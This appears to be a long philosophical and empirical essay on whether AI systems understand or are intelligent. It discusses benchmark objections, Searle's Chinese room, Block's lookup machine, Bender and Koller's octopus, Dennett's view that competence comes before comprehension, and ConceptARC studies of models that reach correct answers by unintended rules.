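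Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) generalise the point in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, since revised to answer Chen and colleagues. A score reflects both what a system is capable of and what it has already encountered, and it can't show how much is due to each. Adding tiers of tests doesn't help if each test has this defect.

One remedy is to set problems whose answers cannot be in the training data. In December 2025 Agüera y Arcas suggested to Crockett a test of only unsolved math problems, on which any score above zero would require correct and original work. He thought this standard for intelligence was too high because most people would never meet it, though models have since done so.

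Quattrociocchi and colleagues tried to discount such results in advance. Models had already solved some of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Citing Terence Tao, another mathematician, they attributed this to rapid search and recombination of existing techniques, and added that some Erdős problems had stayed open only because they were obscure. The proofs of November 2026 have made this argument out of date. It is hard to argue that Claude picked an easy problem in the Riemann hypothesis, which was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky observed, in a post quoted by Mowshowitz, that it was also the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

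The objection that the proof only recombines known techniques applies to human proofs too, since every proof puts accepted steps in a new order. Turing asked who could be certain that their own original work was not just "the effect of following well-known general principles". If recombination can prove the Riemann hypothesis, calling a system's work recombination no longer implies a limit on what the system can achieve. Aaronson (2026) makes this point ironically in his title, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, which uses a dismissive term from 2021 for a model that only recombines patterns in its training text. So many people missed the irony that he had to add a note.

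Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived, because an exceptional mathematician had guided the work for months. The guidance shows that Claude did not work independently, but it is weaker evidence against Claude's intelligence, since few mathematicians could have proved the hypothesis even with Alpöge's guidance. Marcus also complained that the proof was 250,000 pages long, but a much shorter version followed three days later.

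Some other parts of the reply have held up better than others. Astra's results on unfamiliar games count against the claims that models cannot cope with novelty and that they struggle with long tasks, since some of the games were hundreds of moves long. The objection about reliability still stands, given how often some leading models guess and their results on Epoch AI's office tasks. Chen and colleagues can respond that people make mistakes too, but people's mistakes differ from those of models. Nikolasdi, another commenter on Daily Nous, pointed out that a philosophy professor can say roughly where their own answers may be wrong.

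### Does it matter how a system gets its answers?

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that quite different processes can produce similar behaviour. In a classic experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when they had never seen the pictures before, but nobody concluded that pigeons reason flexibly. In a more recent comparison, language models often rated news sources much as people did, but used different criteria and were confident where people held back.

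This is true, but a different process is not necessarily a worse one. Subasioglu and Subasioglu, who want machines that work more as people do, distinguish human-like intelligence from human-level intelligence, and a system can have one without the other. A difference in process matters for performance if it makes the system fail somewhere, and more varied tests can reveal where. The pigeons' limits appear on other tasks, and the models' misplaced confidence about news sources is itself a difference in behaviour. Both examples support testing behaviour more thoroughly.

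The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a stronger case on Daily Nous. He agrees that people infer intelligence from behaviour, but he treats this as an inference to the best explanation, which must take account of everything else they know. A glance is normally enough to identify fruit in a grocery shop, but not for someone who knows that many people have been working hard to make things that look like fruit. Likewise, we know that other people have brains like ours and grew up much as we did, and that a large team of engineers built the language model. The same behaviour can therefore justify inferring intelligence in a person but not in a machine.

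Maudlin's argument defeats the fairness premise as it stands. Fairness requires the same rules of inference, but those rules can lead to different conclusions when background knowledge differs. Background knowledge only changes how much evidence one needs, though. A plastic apple may look real, but tasting it reveals that it isn't. If something from a factory also tasted like an apple, rotted like one, and had pips that grew into apple trees, its origin would hardly matter. Similarly, imitation becomes a less plausible explanation of a model's success as the tasks become more varied and less familiar.

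Another commenter asked whether any performance could be good enough by itself. Maudlin said no, because a machine that looked up every reply in a vast table would perform just as well without being intelligent. This shows that behaviour cannot guarantee intelligence, though it could still be very good evidence of it.

### A mechanism that engineers know

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as two black boxes, when only the human mind is one. Nobody fully understands how the mind produces behaviour, so there is no alternative to intelligence as an explanation. Language models work by statistically predicting tokens, the pieces of words in which they process text, and Vannacci thinks this known mechanism is enough to explain what they do. On this view, showing that a machine is intelligent would require evidence that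 its known mechanism cannot fully explain its behaviour.

However, knowing what a network was trained to do doesn't explain the abilities it acquires. In 2015 Agüera y Arcas's team at Google was building next-word predictors for phone keyboards. The engineers knew the training objective, but he told MIT's Poggio Lab that he had not expected it to produce general intelligence and knew nobody who had claimed it would. The objective determines what training rewards, but not the procedure the network learns. A network trained to multiply may store a table of answers or find a method that works for new numbers, and we can't tell which from its objective alone.

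Natural selection is a similar case. Eyes evolved because they helped animals survive and reproduce, but that fact does not explain how an eye focuses, and nobody infers from it that animals cannot really see. Bergen, one of the four who made the argument, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems. Developers now also train models to reason and act, so token prediction is no longer the whole objective.

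Vannacci might mean the mechanism in full detail, with every weight and every multiplication. That accounts for all of a model's outputs, just as a complete theory of the brain would account for everything people say and do. If a full account of the mechanism removes the need to mention understanding, then a complete neuroscience would remove the need to mention human understanding too, although nothing about people would have changed. Gases still have temperatures even though physicists have explained temperature as the motion of molecules. Turing had noticed the feeling behind objections of this kind. People tend to find a machine's method "really rather base" once someone describes it.

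Vannacci could answer that no discovery about nerve cells would show that people lack intelligence, because he says the concept comes from people. That seems right, and it explains why people do not have to pass a test. But it does not show that having a known mechanism prevents anything else from being intelligent. The remaining part of the objection is close to Maudlin's point. Models learn from text that intelligent people wrote, so imitation is always a possible explanation of their behaviour, and one has to rule it out.

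### From language to generality

Agüera y Arcas thinks machines became general well before any of these results. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task because a model needs knowledge of the world to predict text well, and people can describe almost any task in words.

LaMDA, a Google chatbot that he stayed up late talking to in 2021, convinced him. It was poor by current standards, but he told Poggio Lab that it could write a short working function that was not in its training data and explain why a joke was funny. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig particularly emphasized the ability to follow new instructions. For example, a user can invent the word "equiantonyms", define it as a pair of opposites with the same number of letters, and ask for examples, to which "love" and "hate" would be a correct answer. They compared the models of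 2023 with ENIAC, the computer of 1945, which was slow and unreliable by later standards but, unlike its predecessors, was general-purpose.

The comparison with ENIAC overstates how reliable those models were. A general-purpose computer runs any program correctly if it has enough time and memory and does not break down, whereas the models could attempt almost anything but often failed.

Some abilities may depend on things that text records badly. Google co-founder Sergey Brin thinks the physical world is what AGI still lacks (Liang, 2026, *Google co-founder says AGI's missing piece is the physical world, not language*). Agüera y Arcas told Poggio Lab that memory remains unsolved. A model can process a text the length of *The Lord of the Rings* at once, but it does not discard instructions that the user has since changed, so it gets worse as a conversation goes on. He has not been entirely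 consistent about AGI's arrival. An essay he co-wrote, published a week after Musser's article, states in its summary that AGI "may arrive" through societies of agents (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026, *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*), though the term presumably means something more ambitious there.

Agüera y Arcas (2025) counts performance as real intelligence because he defines intelligence, like life, by what it does. In *What is Intelligence?*, he imagines an artificial kidney made of carbon nanotubes. He argues that a patient who needed one would not care about the material, and that if the device does what a kidney does, it is a kidney. He also warns scientists against claiming that something appears to be one thing by every test we can devise but is really another.

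The warning is reasonable, but it gives no reason to prefer tests of behaviour over other tests. Researchers can also look inside a neural network and test how it reaches its answers. Someone who thinks understanding is an internal structure can therefore accept the warning and still ask for evidence of that structure. The warning is a problem only for those who think understanding is a conscious state that no test could detect.

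## Thought experiments in which performance comes without understanding

Maudlin's vast lookup table is one of several imaginary systems that behave as a person with understanding would but, their inventors argue, understand nothing. If even one such system is possible, performance does not guarantee understanding. The best-known example comes from the philosopher John Searle, who was responding to fairly modest programs.

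### The Chinese room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. Suppose a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Readers asked whether he ate the hamburger will say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's programs could do the same because they stored a "script", a description of what normally happens in restaurants. Some AI researchers thought such a program literally understood the story.

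In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined doing the job of a program that answers questions about stories, to test whether such a program understands them. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. He follows the rules and passes back more Chinese symbols. Without his knowing it, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he returns answers. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English. To the people outside, both sets of answers are equally good, but he understands only the English stories. Since he does everything a computer running the program would do, Searle concluded that the computer would not understand Chinese either.

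Others had already imagined people carrying out programs without knowing what the programs did. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mentions a chess program that Turing wrote for a "paper machine", in which a person follows written instructions without needing to know chess. In a 1961 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 students in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian.

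In 1984 Searle gave a more general argument:

1. Programs are purely formal. Their rules apply to symbols because of their shape, whatever the symbols stand for.
2. Minds have meaning. Thoughts and beliefs are about things.
3. Form alone is not enough for meaning.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

The room is meant to support the third premise. The thought experiment applies to any program, including a language model. The rule book would then consist of the model's weights and instructions to multiply and add, and Searle would still learn no Chinese by following it. He accepted that machines can think, since he considered brains to be machines, and he thought that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain would think too. But he claimed that running the right program would not be enough to make a machine think.

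There is a gap between the premises and the conclusion, because a program is text, whereas a running computer is a physical object in which voltages cause other voltages. The philosopher David Chalmers parodied the argument by reasoning that recipes are purely formal, form alone is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. Searle answered this kind of objection by arguing that the physical effects of a particular computer cannot matter, because the same program can run on something that lacks them, such as a system of water pipes. But everything that runs the program shares a pattern of cause and effect, in which each state brings about the next. The third premise has to hold for this pattern as well as for symbols on paper, and the room is Searle's main evidence that it does.

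### Does something else in the room understand?

The most common reply, known as the systems reply, is that the whole system understands Chinese even if Searle does not. In the room, he is only one component, like the processor in a computer. The system also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper.

Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system but still would not know that a certain symbol refers to hamburgers. If he does not understand Chinese, he argued, the system cannot understand it either, because the system is just a part of him.

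That last step is doubtful. The philosopher Jack Copeland pointed out that parts of our brains may solve the tensor equations we need to catch a cricket ball, even if we have no idea how to solve them. Another philosopher, David Cole, imagined the people outside asking more personal questions, such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The program would produce the Chinese answers without using Searle's memories or opinions, and the answers would not be true of him. If anyone understands the Chinese, it is someone with a different history and character, so we learn little from Searle's failure to understand. Maudlin made a similar point in 1989.

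Searle had considered the idea of a second mind in the same head. He objected that the part of him that speaks English knows the stories are about restaurants, while the Chinese part knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". He also thought that the only reason to believe in the second mind was its behaviour, and the dispute was about whether behaviour is enough. He added that if having an input, an output and a program were enough, his stomach might understand things too, because one can describe digestion as information processing.

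Searle's comparison with the stomach is weak, because a stomach, unlike the room, does not answer questions. But he was right that the systems reply gives no evidence of understanding apart from behaviour. The exchange is a draw, because the reply identifies something that might understand Chinese without showing that it does, and Searle showed only that the man does not.

The room is also harder to imagine than it seems. A typical language model with 100 billion weights does about 200 billion multiplications and additions for each token. At one operation a second, Searle would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single token. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compared the room to a dark room where someone waves a magnet. The waving produces electromagnetic waves, but their frequency is far too low for anyone to see light, so an observer might wrongly conclude that light is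 not an electromagnetic wave. Maudlin saw no reason why a very slow system could not think. The room's slowness does not prove that it understands, but it makes people's immediate reaction to the room less trustworthy.

Asking a system whether it understands does not help us find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2024 conversation in which ChatGPT first said it understood English words, then agreed that Searle's argument applied to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension. A model trained on what people have written about the question could easily produce either answer.

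### Cameras, arms and simulated nerve cells

People at Yale suggested to Searle that the computer should control a robot with a camera, arms and legs. The suggestion is appealing because most of us know what hamburgers are from seeing and eating them, and a robot could learn about them in a similar way.

Searle replied that anyone who makes this suggestion already concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough, because the suggestion adds a causal connection with the world. He also argued that the connection would not help. If he sat inside the robot, the camera's output would reach him as more symbols. He would not know that these came from a camera, or that some of the symbols he passed out moved the robot's legs.

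Searle was right that anyone who relies on the robot has given up the claim that running a program is enough by itself for understanding. But his second point, like his answer to the systems reply, shows only that the man inside doesn't understand. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a robot's internal symbols might have meaning if they had the right causal connections with the world, and that a connection passing through a man in the robot's head is not the right kind. The failure of that connection does not show that all others would fail.

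Several theories of meaning support Fodor. According to one, roughly, a state of a system represents kiwis if it has a suitable causal connection with kiwis and the system uses it to keep track of them. The system could be a brain, a computer or even a set of pipes. Searle rejected such theories, so his disagreement with Fodor depends on a wider dispute about what meaning is.

Researchers at Berkeley and MIT proposed instead to simulate every nerve firing in the brain of a native speaker who is answering the Chinese questions. They thought it would be odd to say that the speaker understands but an exact copy of the activity does not. Searle found this a strange proposal from AI researchers, who had hoped to explain the mind without studying the brain. He imagined the man in the room operating an enormous set of water pipes, with a valve for each connection between nerve cells. The pipes produce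 the right answers, but Searle held that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He thought the simulation copied the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to produce mental states.

The pipes are less convincing than the original room, where Searle could report from the inside that he understood nothing. Nobody can report what it is like to be a set of pipes, so the example relies on a feeling that plumbing cannot think. Brains can seem just as unlikely to think. The psychologist Steven Pinker cites a science fiction story in which aliens refuse to believe that humans think, because human heads are full of meat.

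The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing someone's brain cells one by one with chips that respond to signals exactly as the cells did. If Searle is right, Pylyshyn wrote, the person would keep talking normally but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. Searle can accept this, but he must then explain what the cells have that the chips lack. He said it was an empirical question which materials have the right causal powers, so he never identified the missing property. But his opponents have not shown that the pattern of activity is sufficient for meaning.

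Copeland found a further problem for Searle. Suppose a man with pencil and paper simulates a neural network made of real electrical units by working out what each unit will do. Searle insists that a simulation can lack properties of the thing it simulates, so the man's failure to understand Chinese cannot show that the network fails to understand it.

### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Searle asked why anyone would expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand, when nobody expects a simulation of a rainstorm to drench them and simulating photosynthesis makes no sugar.

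But some simulations do produce the real thing. If a program simulates a mechanical desk calculator and multiplies 47 by 36, it gets 1,692, the correct total for an invoice for 47 chairs at $36 each. Searle would say that the computer doesn't understand what the digits mean. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* says that even a computer's calculation is "as-if" on the view he called weak AI, which treats computers only as useful tools for studying the mind. That seems too strict, because a pupil who has learnt long multiplication by rote has still multiplied, even if they cannot explain why the second row moves one place to the left.

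Chalmers proposed a rule for telling these cases apart. A simulation of something is the real thing if being that thing depends only on how its parts affect one another, not on what they are made of. By this rule, a simulation of multiplication is real multiplication, since wheels, transistors or a pupil with a pencil can all multiply, but a simulated rainstorm is not a real one, because rain has to be water.

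The philosopher John Haugeland used diamonds to make a related distinction. A simulated diamond, such as a piece of cut glass, only looks like a diamond. A synthetic diamond is made in a laboratory but is real, because its carbon atoms are arranged as in a natural diamond. Artificial intelligence could likewise be fake intelligence, or real intelligence that people have manufactured. Chemists agree on what makes something a diamond and can test for it. Whether artificial intelligence is real depends on what understanding is, and there is no such agreement about that.

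| If understanding is | It resembles | What would decide whether a machine has it |
|---|---|---|
| An ability | A calculation | Performance on varied and unfamiliar tasks |
| An internal structure | A calculation by a particular method | Evidence of how the machine reaches its answers |
| A conscious state that depends on organisation | A calculation | Whether the machine has the right organisation |
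| A conscious state that depends on biology | A storm | Whether the machine has the right physical properties |

Searle's later writings tie understanding to consciousness, so the last two rows matter most for his argument. Brain research could help decide between them. Some work on anaesthesia suggests that people lose consciousness when the flow of information between parts of the cortex breaks down, which fits the view that organisation is what matters. This is weak evidence, because an anaesthetic also changes the brain's chemistry.

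Some critics instead argue from evolution that if a creature without understanding could behave exactly like one with it, natural selection could not favour the one that understands. Understanding would make no difference to survival, and it would be a mystery why anyone has it. But natural selection acts only on creatures that actually exist. Understanding may have been the easiest way for animals to evolve flexible behaviour, even if engineers can achieve the same behaviour without it.

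McCarthy and colleagues conjectured only that a machine can simulate every feature of intelligence. To conclude that such a machine would think, one has to add that whatever simulates a feature of intelligence also has that feature. The storm example shows that this is not true of simulation in general, so it needs a separate argument for each feature. The argument is easy for problem solving. If a machine simulating a mathematician produces a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the proof is real regardless of what the machine understood. Whether a machine that simulates understanding actually understands depends on which row of the table is right.

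If understanding is, for example, an internal structure, a machine that only matches people's answers may lack it. So the Dartmouth conjecture could be true of every feature of intelligence without settling whether the machine understands anything.

### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He granted for the sake of argument that one could define a sensible response, then described a machine that always gives sensible responses but is plainly not intelligent.

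Only a finite number of conversations can be typed in an hour. Block imagined a large team of programmers recording every one in which the machine's side makes sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds a recorded conversation that starts with it and types the next line. When the interrogator answers, it finds a conversation that starts with all three lines, and so on. A neater version stores a branching tree, with one reply to each thing the interrogator might say at each point. Block thought the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers.

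Block compared his machine with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly. The man copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. Making him play a single opponent would expose him, but no question typed within the hour would expose the machine.

However, nobody could build this machine. If the interrogator had only ten sensible things to say at each of 100 turns, the tree would have 10¹⁰⁰ branches. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if each atom could store a whole branch, the machine would need 10²⁰ universes. Real conversations allow far more choices. Block considered an estimate of about 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings of 100 sentences. If the interrogator had 10¹⁵ choices at each turn, the tree would have more branches than the universe has atoms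 by the sixth remark.

In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated how long a test a memorizing machine could pass, given the physical limits on how much information a region of space can hold and how quickly signals can cross it. He concluded that it could pass a test of no more than a few seconds, a result he summarised in *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015).

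Block anticipated and answered this sort of objection. He was attacking a definition, and a definition has to hold for every case that makes sense, including physically impossible ones. If someone defined a bachelor as a man who lives alone, one imaginary married man living alone would refute the definition. The reply works, so if Block's machine is unintelligent, intelligence must depend partly on how a system produces its behaviour, not just on its capacity to behave in certain ways.

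McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, pointed out that programmers often speed up a program by computing its answers in advance and storing them. An automatic series of such changes could in principle turn an intelligent program into Block's table, without anyone thinking up the replies. McDermott argued that anyone who credits the original program with mental states should also credit the table with them. This makes it less obvious that the table is unintelligent, but the conclusion is hard to accept, because a pupil who reads 7 × 8 = 56 from a printed table isn't working anything out, even if whoever made the table did.

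*Behaviorism and psychologism* objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, reveals its lack of intelligence. The machine cannot know about anything that happened after its programmers finished, but Block argued that someone on a desert island could be just as ignorant of the news and still be intelligent.

Block's argument does not show that behaviour is poor evidence of intelligence in machines that people can build. Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, argue that Turing never meant to define thinking and only needed his test to work in the actual world. In that world, a machine cannot pass a long and varied test by looking everything up. For example, a language model of a trillion bytes has 8 × 10¹² bits, but 13 turns with ten choices at each allow 10¹³ possible conversations. The model therefore has to produce most of its replies from something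 more general than a list.

Whatever produces a machine's performance may or may not amount to understanding. Block suggested that a much smaller table than the one in his thought experiment, combined with tricks like those of ELIZA, might do as well as an ordinary person in a conversation, since people get bored and misread things. His machine is therefore a good reason to make tests long, varied and unfamiliar, but not to ignore their results.

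The philosopher Daniel Dennett tried to save the definition by adding the condition that a system respond sensibly without needing explosive growth in resources as the conversation gets longer. Block replied that this concedes his main point, because the condition concerns what happens inside the system. He also thought it might exclude people, whose brains may only postpone this growth. The concession is small in practice, though, because we can rule out a complete lookup table by checking how much a machine stores, without knowing how it works.

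### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made a narrower claim than Searle's. They argued that a system trained only on the form of language has "a priori no way to learn meaning", not that programs cannot understand language. The dispute had begun with a blog post and a long argument on Twitter in 2018, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate.

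The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and connected by an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is extremely good at finding patterns. After listening for a long time, it can predict how B will answer A. It then cuts the cable and takes B's place.

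The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a new coconut catapult and how to build it, the octopus can send back something like "Great job!", because B used to answer such news that way. Then an angry bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick and has no idea how to help.

Bender and Koller defined meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns things outside language. They argued that the octopus, which has only the expressions, cannot work out what the speakers intend. They made the same argument about a system that is given the text of many computer programs but never shown what happens when they run, which they said cannot learn what the programs do.

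The argument is strongest for the final link between a word and a thing, but text can teach a lot about how things are related. From enough messages, the octopus could learn that coconuts grow on trees, fall, float and break when hit with a rock. If it later visited the beach, it might be able to pick out the coconuts from this description. It would then be strange to say that it had learnt nothing about the word's meaning from the cable.

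The bear example is also less convincing than it was in 2020. Bender and Koller gave A's plea to GPT-2, a model trained only on text, and its replies were useless. Later models that learned almost entirely from text could give sensible advice. A defender of the argument can answer that these models, unlike the octopus, were trained on a great deal of text about bears, and that their advice does not show that they know what a bear is. But then useful advice no longer tests whether a system has learnt meaning.

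Today's leading models also differ from the octopus because they train on images and by acting. They see pictures of mugs along with the word "mug". They write programs, run them and find out whether they work, which is information the model in Bender and Koller's code example lacked. GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games by pressing keys and seeing what happened. These models still make mistakes about what is in a picture, so their words are imperfectly connected to what they see, but their training is no longer restricted to form.

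One might object, as Searle did to the robot, that an image reaches a neural network as a list of numbers, which is just more form. Bender and Koller cannot make this objection without extending their claim, which is only about systems trained on form alone. The objection also seems to imply that people's words have no meaning, because a mug reaches a person's brain as electrical pulses in the optic nerve, and these are no more like a mug than a list of numbers is. Searle would say that the brain does something with the pulses that no program can do, but this reply relies on the causal powers he left unidentified.

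A system also does not need every human sense to understand language. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child, learned language through touch, as when her teacher spelled "water" into one of her hands while water ran over the other. Rapaport has compared her with the man in the Chinese room. A model that learns from pictures but has never touched anything might understand "red" better than "heavy".

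### Competence before comprehension

In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett argued that competence usually comes first and that nature builds comprehension out of it. He thought the Chinese room and similar examples reverse this order, reflecting the common assumption that someone has to understand a task to do it well. Natural selection produced wings without understanding flight, and termites build elaborate mounds without a plan. Turing's machines showed something similar for arithmetic, because a machine can add correctly without knowing what addition is.

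On this view, comprehension consists of many competences and is not an extra ingredient that a system either has or lacks. A child may first recite the number words, then count apples, then add, then notice that 7 + 5 and 5 + 7 give the same result, and finally explain why. Each step is another competence, and it would be arbitrary to pick one as the moment when the child starts to understand numbers. A machine might likewise have some of the competences that make up human understanding and lack others.

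Searle allowed for degrees of understanding. He said he understood French less well than English, and German less well still, but he put the computer's understanding at zero. McCarthy had written in 1979 that even a machine as simple as a thermostat can be said to have beliefs, and Searle replied that a theory of the mind that does not distinguish people from thermostats is false. Dennett's view is closer to McCarthy's. He thought we attribute beliefs to people, animals and machines because this helps us predict what they will do. But he could still distinguish people from thermostats, because a person has an enormous number of competences that work together, while a thermostat has a single, very simple one.

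This also explains why Dennett thought the room misleads people. We picture a man shuffling a few slips of paper, but a program that could answer any question in Chinese would need a vast amount of knowledge, and ways of checking and using it. Once we include all this, it is less obvious that nothing in the room understands. In 1987, however, he thought it unlikely in practice that anything but a human brain could run the right sort of program, partly because speed matters so much. That doubt has become harder to maintain now that computers hold fluent conversations.

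Dennett's account fits current models better than a simple yes or no about whether they understand. A model that can prove a theorem but miscounts the mugs in a picture may understand some things and not others, and researchers can look for the missing competences one by one. But Dennett did not specify which competences add up to comprehension, and anyone who thinks understanding is a conscious state will doubt that any number of competences could be enough. Block's machine has every competence that an hour's conversation can reveal and still seems to comprehend nothing, so Dennett needed his condition on resources to exclude it.

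## Experiments that look for understanding behind correct answers

On Dennett's view, researchers can look for a machine's missing competences one at a time, and several groups have started doing so. What they should look for depends on what understanding is.

If understanding is an ability, it should extend beyond the question asked. A pupil who understands carrying knows that 47 + 36 is 83, and can also work out the answer if people counted in nines (84, because 7 + 6 makes one nine with four left over), find the mistake in someone else's sum, and explain carrying in a way that matches how the pupil adds. A machine with the ability should likewise solve changed versions of a problem, answer "what if" questions and use an idea the way it explains it. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, design tests of this kind for AI agents. In one, the experimenter plants a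 fact early in a task, contradicts it later and checks whether the agent notices.

If understanding is an internal structure, even varied correct answers are not enough to show that a machine has it. Researchers also have to find something inside the machine that does the job of the carried ten, and show that changing it changes the answer in the way they predicted.

Neither kind of test can show whether a machine has conscious experience. If understanding is a conscious state, a machine might pass every test without understanding anything. Upreti and colleagues accept this limit and leave open whether machines understand.

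### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the actual use of it. English grammar allows the sentence "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit ran away", but most people lose track of it. With time and a pencil, they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse and the mouse ran away. They know the grammar, but their memory limits how well they can use it.

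The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020) that people who compare humans with machines must also distinguish performance from competence. Some of the apparent difference in ability between people and image-recognition networks comes from the rules of the test. The networks confidently label some patterns of stripes or speckles as familiar objects, but a network has to pick one of its labels, whereas a person can just say "stripes". People who had to guess which label a machine had chosen did much better than chance.

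One error is to conclude that a machine thinks like a person because its output matches a person's. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) calls this the ascription fallacy. Its main example is Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 that researchers trained further on more than ten million choices people had made in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur's makers proposed it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. It predicts people's choices well, but that is unsurprising because they trained it to do so. Da Pelo and colleagues tested other language models on a standard game in which one choice leads to another and then to a possible reward. Given only a description of the game, these models matched people's behaviour about as closely as Centaur did. A good fit therefore cannot show that Centaur works like a mind, although this result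 does not prove that it works differently.

In *The Simulation of Judgment in LLMs*, Loru and colleagues (2025) had six language models and a group of non-experts rate the reliability of news sites by the same procedure. Both chose criteria, fetched pages from each site and justified a verdict. The models' ratings largely agreed with those of professional raters, but the models reported different criteria from people and seemed to rely more on associations between words and reputations. However, the criteria that the models and people reported may not be the ones that produced their verdicts.

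The opposite error is to deny that a machine has an ability because it does not use that ability as humans do. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf distinguish two forms of this error in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. In the first, a researcher overlooks an obstacle unrelated to the ability. For example, a researcher can test a model's grasp of grammar by asking it whether a sentence is grammatical, or by comparing the probabilities it gives to a correct sentence and an incorrect one. Models often do better on the comparison, because answering the question also requires them to talk about grammar. A more recent case is GPT-6 Astra, whose performance on the ARC-AGI-3 games jumped once an adapter let it keep its reasoning and records. In the second form, a researcher dismisses a model's successful method because people do not use it.

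Someone defending machines could abuse this idea by blaming every failure on some obstacle. The excuse is useful only if researchers can remove the obstacle and see whether the ability appears.

### Correct answers from the wrong rule

ConceptARC uses coloured-grid puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1, but simpler. Its 480 test grids are built around 16 ideas, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports early scores of 91% for people and 25% for GPT-4.

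Two years later the models had caught up, at least when they received the grids as tables of numbers, with a number for each colour. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested whether the models were using the rules the designers intended. They asked three models to state the rule in words as well as produce the grid, then sorted the stated rules by hand. Some were the intended rule, some fitted the examples in an unintended way, and some did not fit them at all.

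| Model | Correct grids, from numbers | Share of those with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct grids, from images | Intended rule, from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People worked from images and got 73% of the grids right on the first attempt. About 7% of their correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule.

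One puzzle shows a row of colours, and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the number codes that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. In a row coded 2, 5, 8, this gives 5, which is in the middle. But if someone swaps the codes of the first two colours, the same picture is coded 5, 2, 8, and Claude's rule still gives 5 although the middle is now 2. The swap would not affect a person who had grasped the idea of a middle, so asking what happens after it distinguishes that idea from Claude's rule.

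The comparison with people has two weaknesses. People saw colours while the models saw numbers, which have an obvious order, so people might take the same shortcuts if they worked from tables of numbers. Also, about 19% of people's correct grids came with a rule that was missing or too unclear to classify. If shortcuts produced all of those grids, people's share would rise from 7% to 26%, almost the same as o3's 27%. That is unlikely, but the true difference could be a good deal smaller than the measured one.

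With images, by contrast, accuracy understates the models' grasp of these ideas. All three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. Gemini produced the right grid only 5.8% of the time but described the right rule four times as often. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, and o3 did much better when it could run image-processing code. Difficulty processing images is an example of the overlooked obstacle that Millière and Rathkopf describe.

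These three models are well out of date. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 1,600 new puzzles built around the same 16 ideas. Each puzzle has three worked examples and ten test grids that all follow one rule. The best of the eight models, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the test grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids on 93% of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23%.

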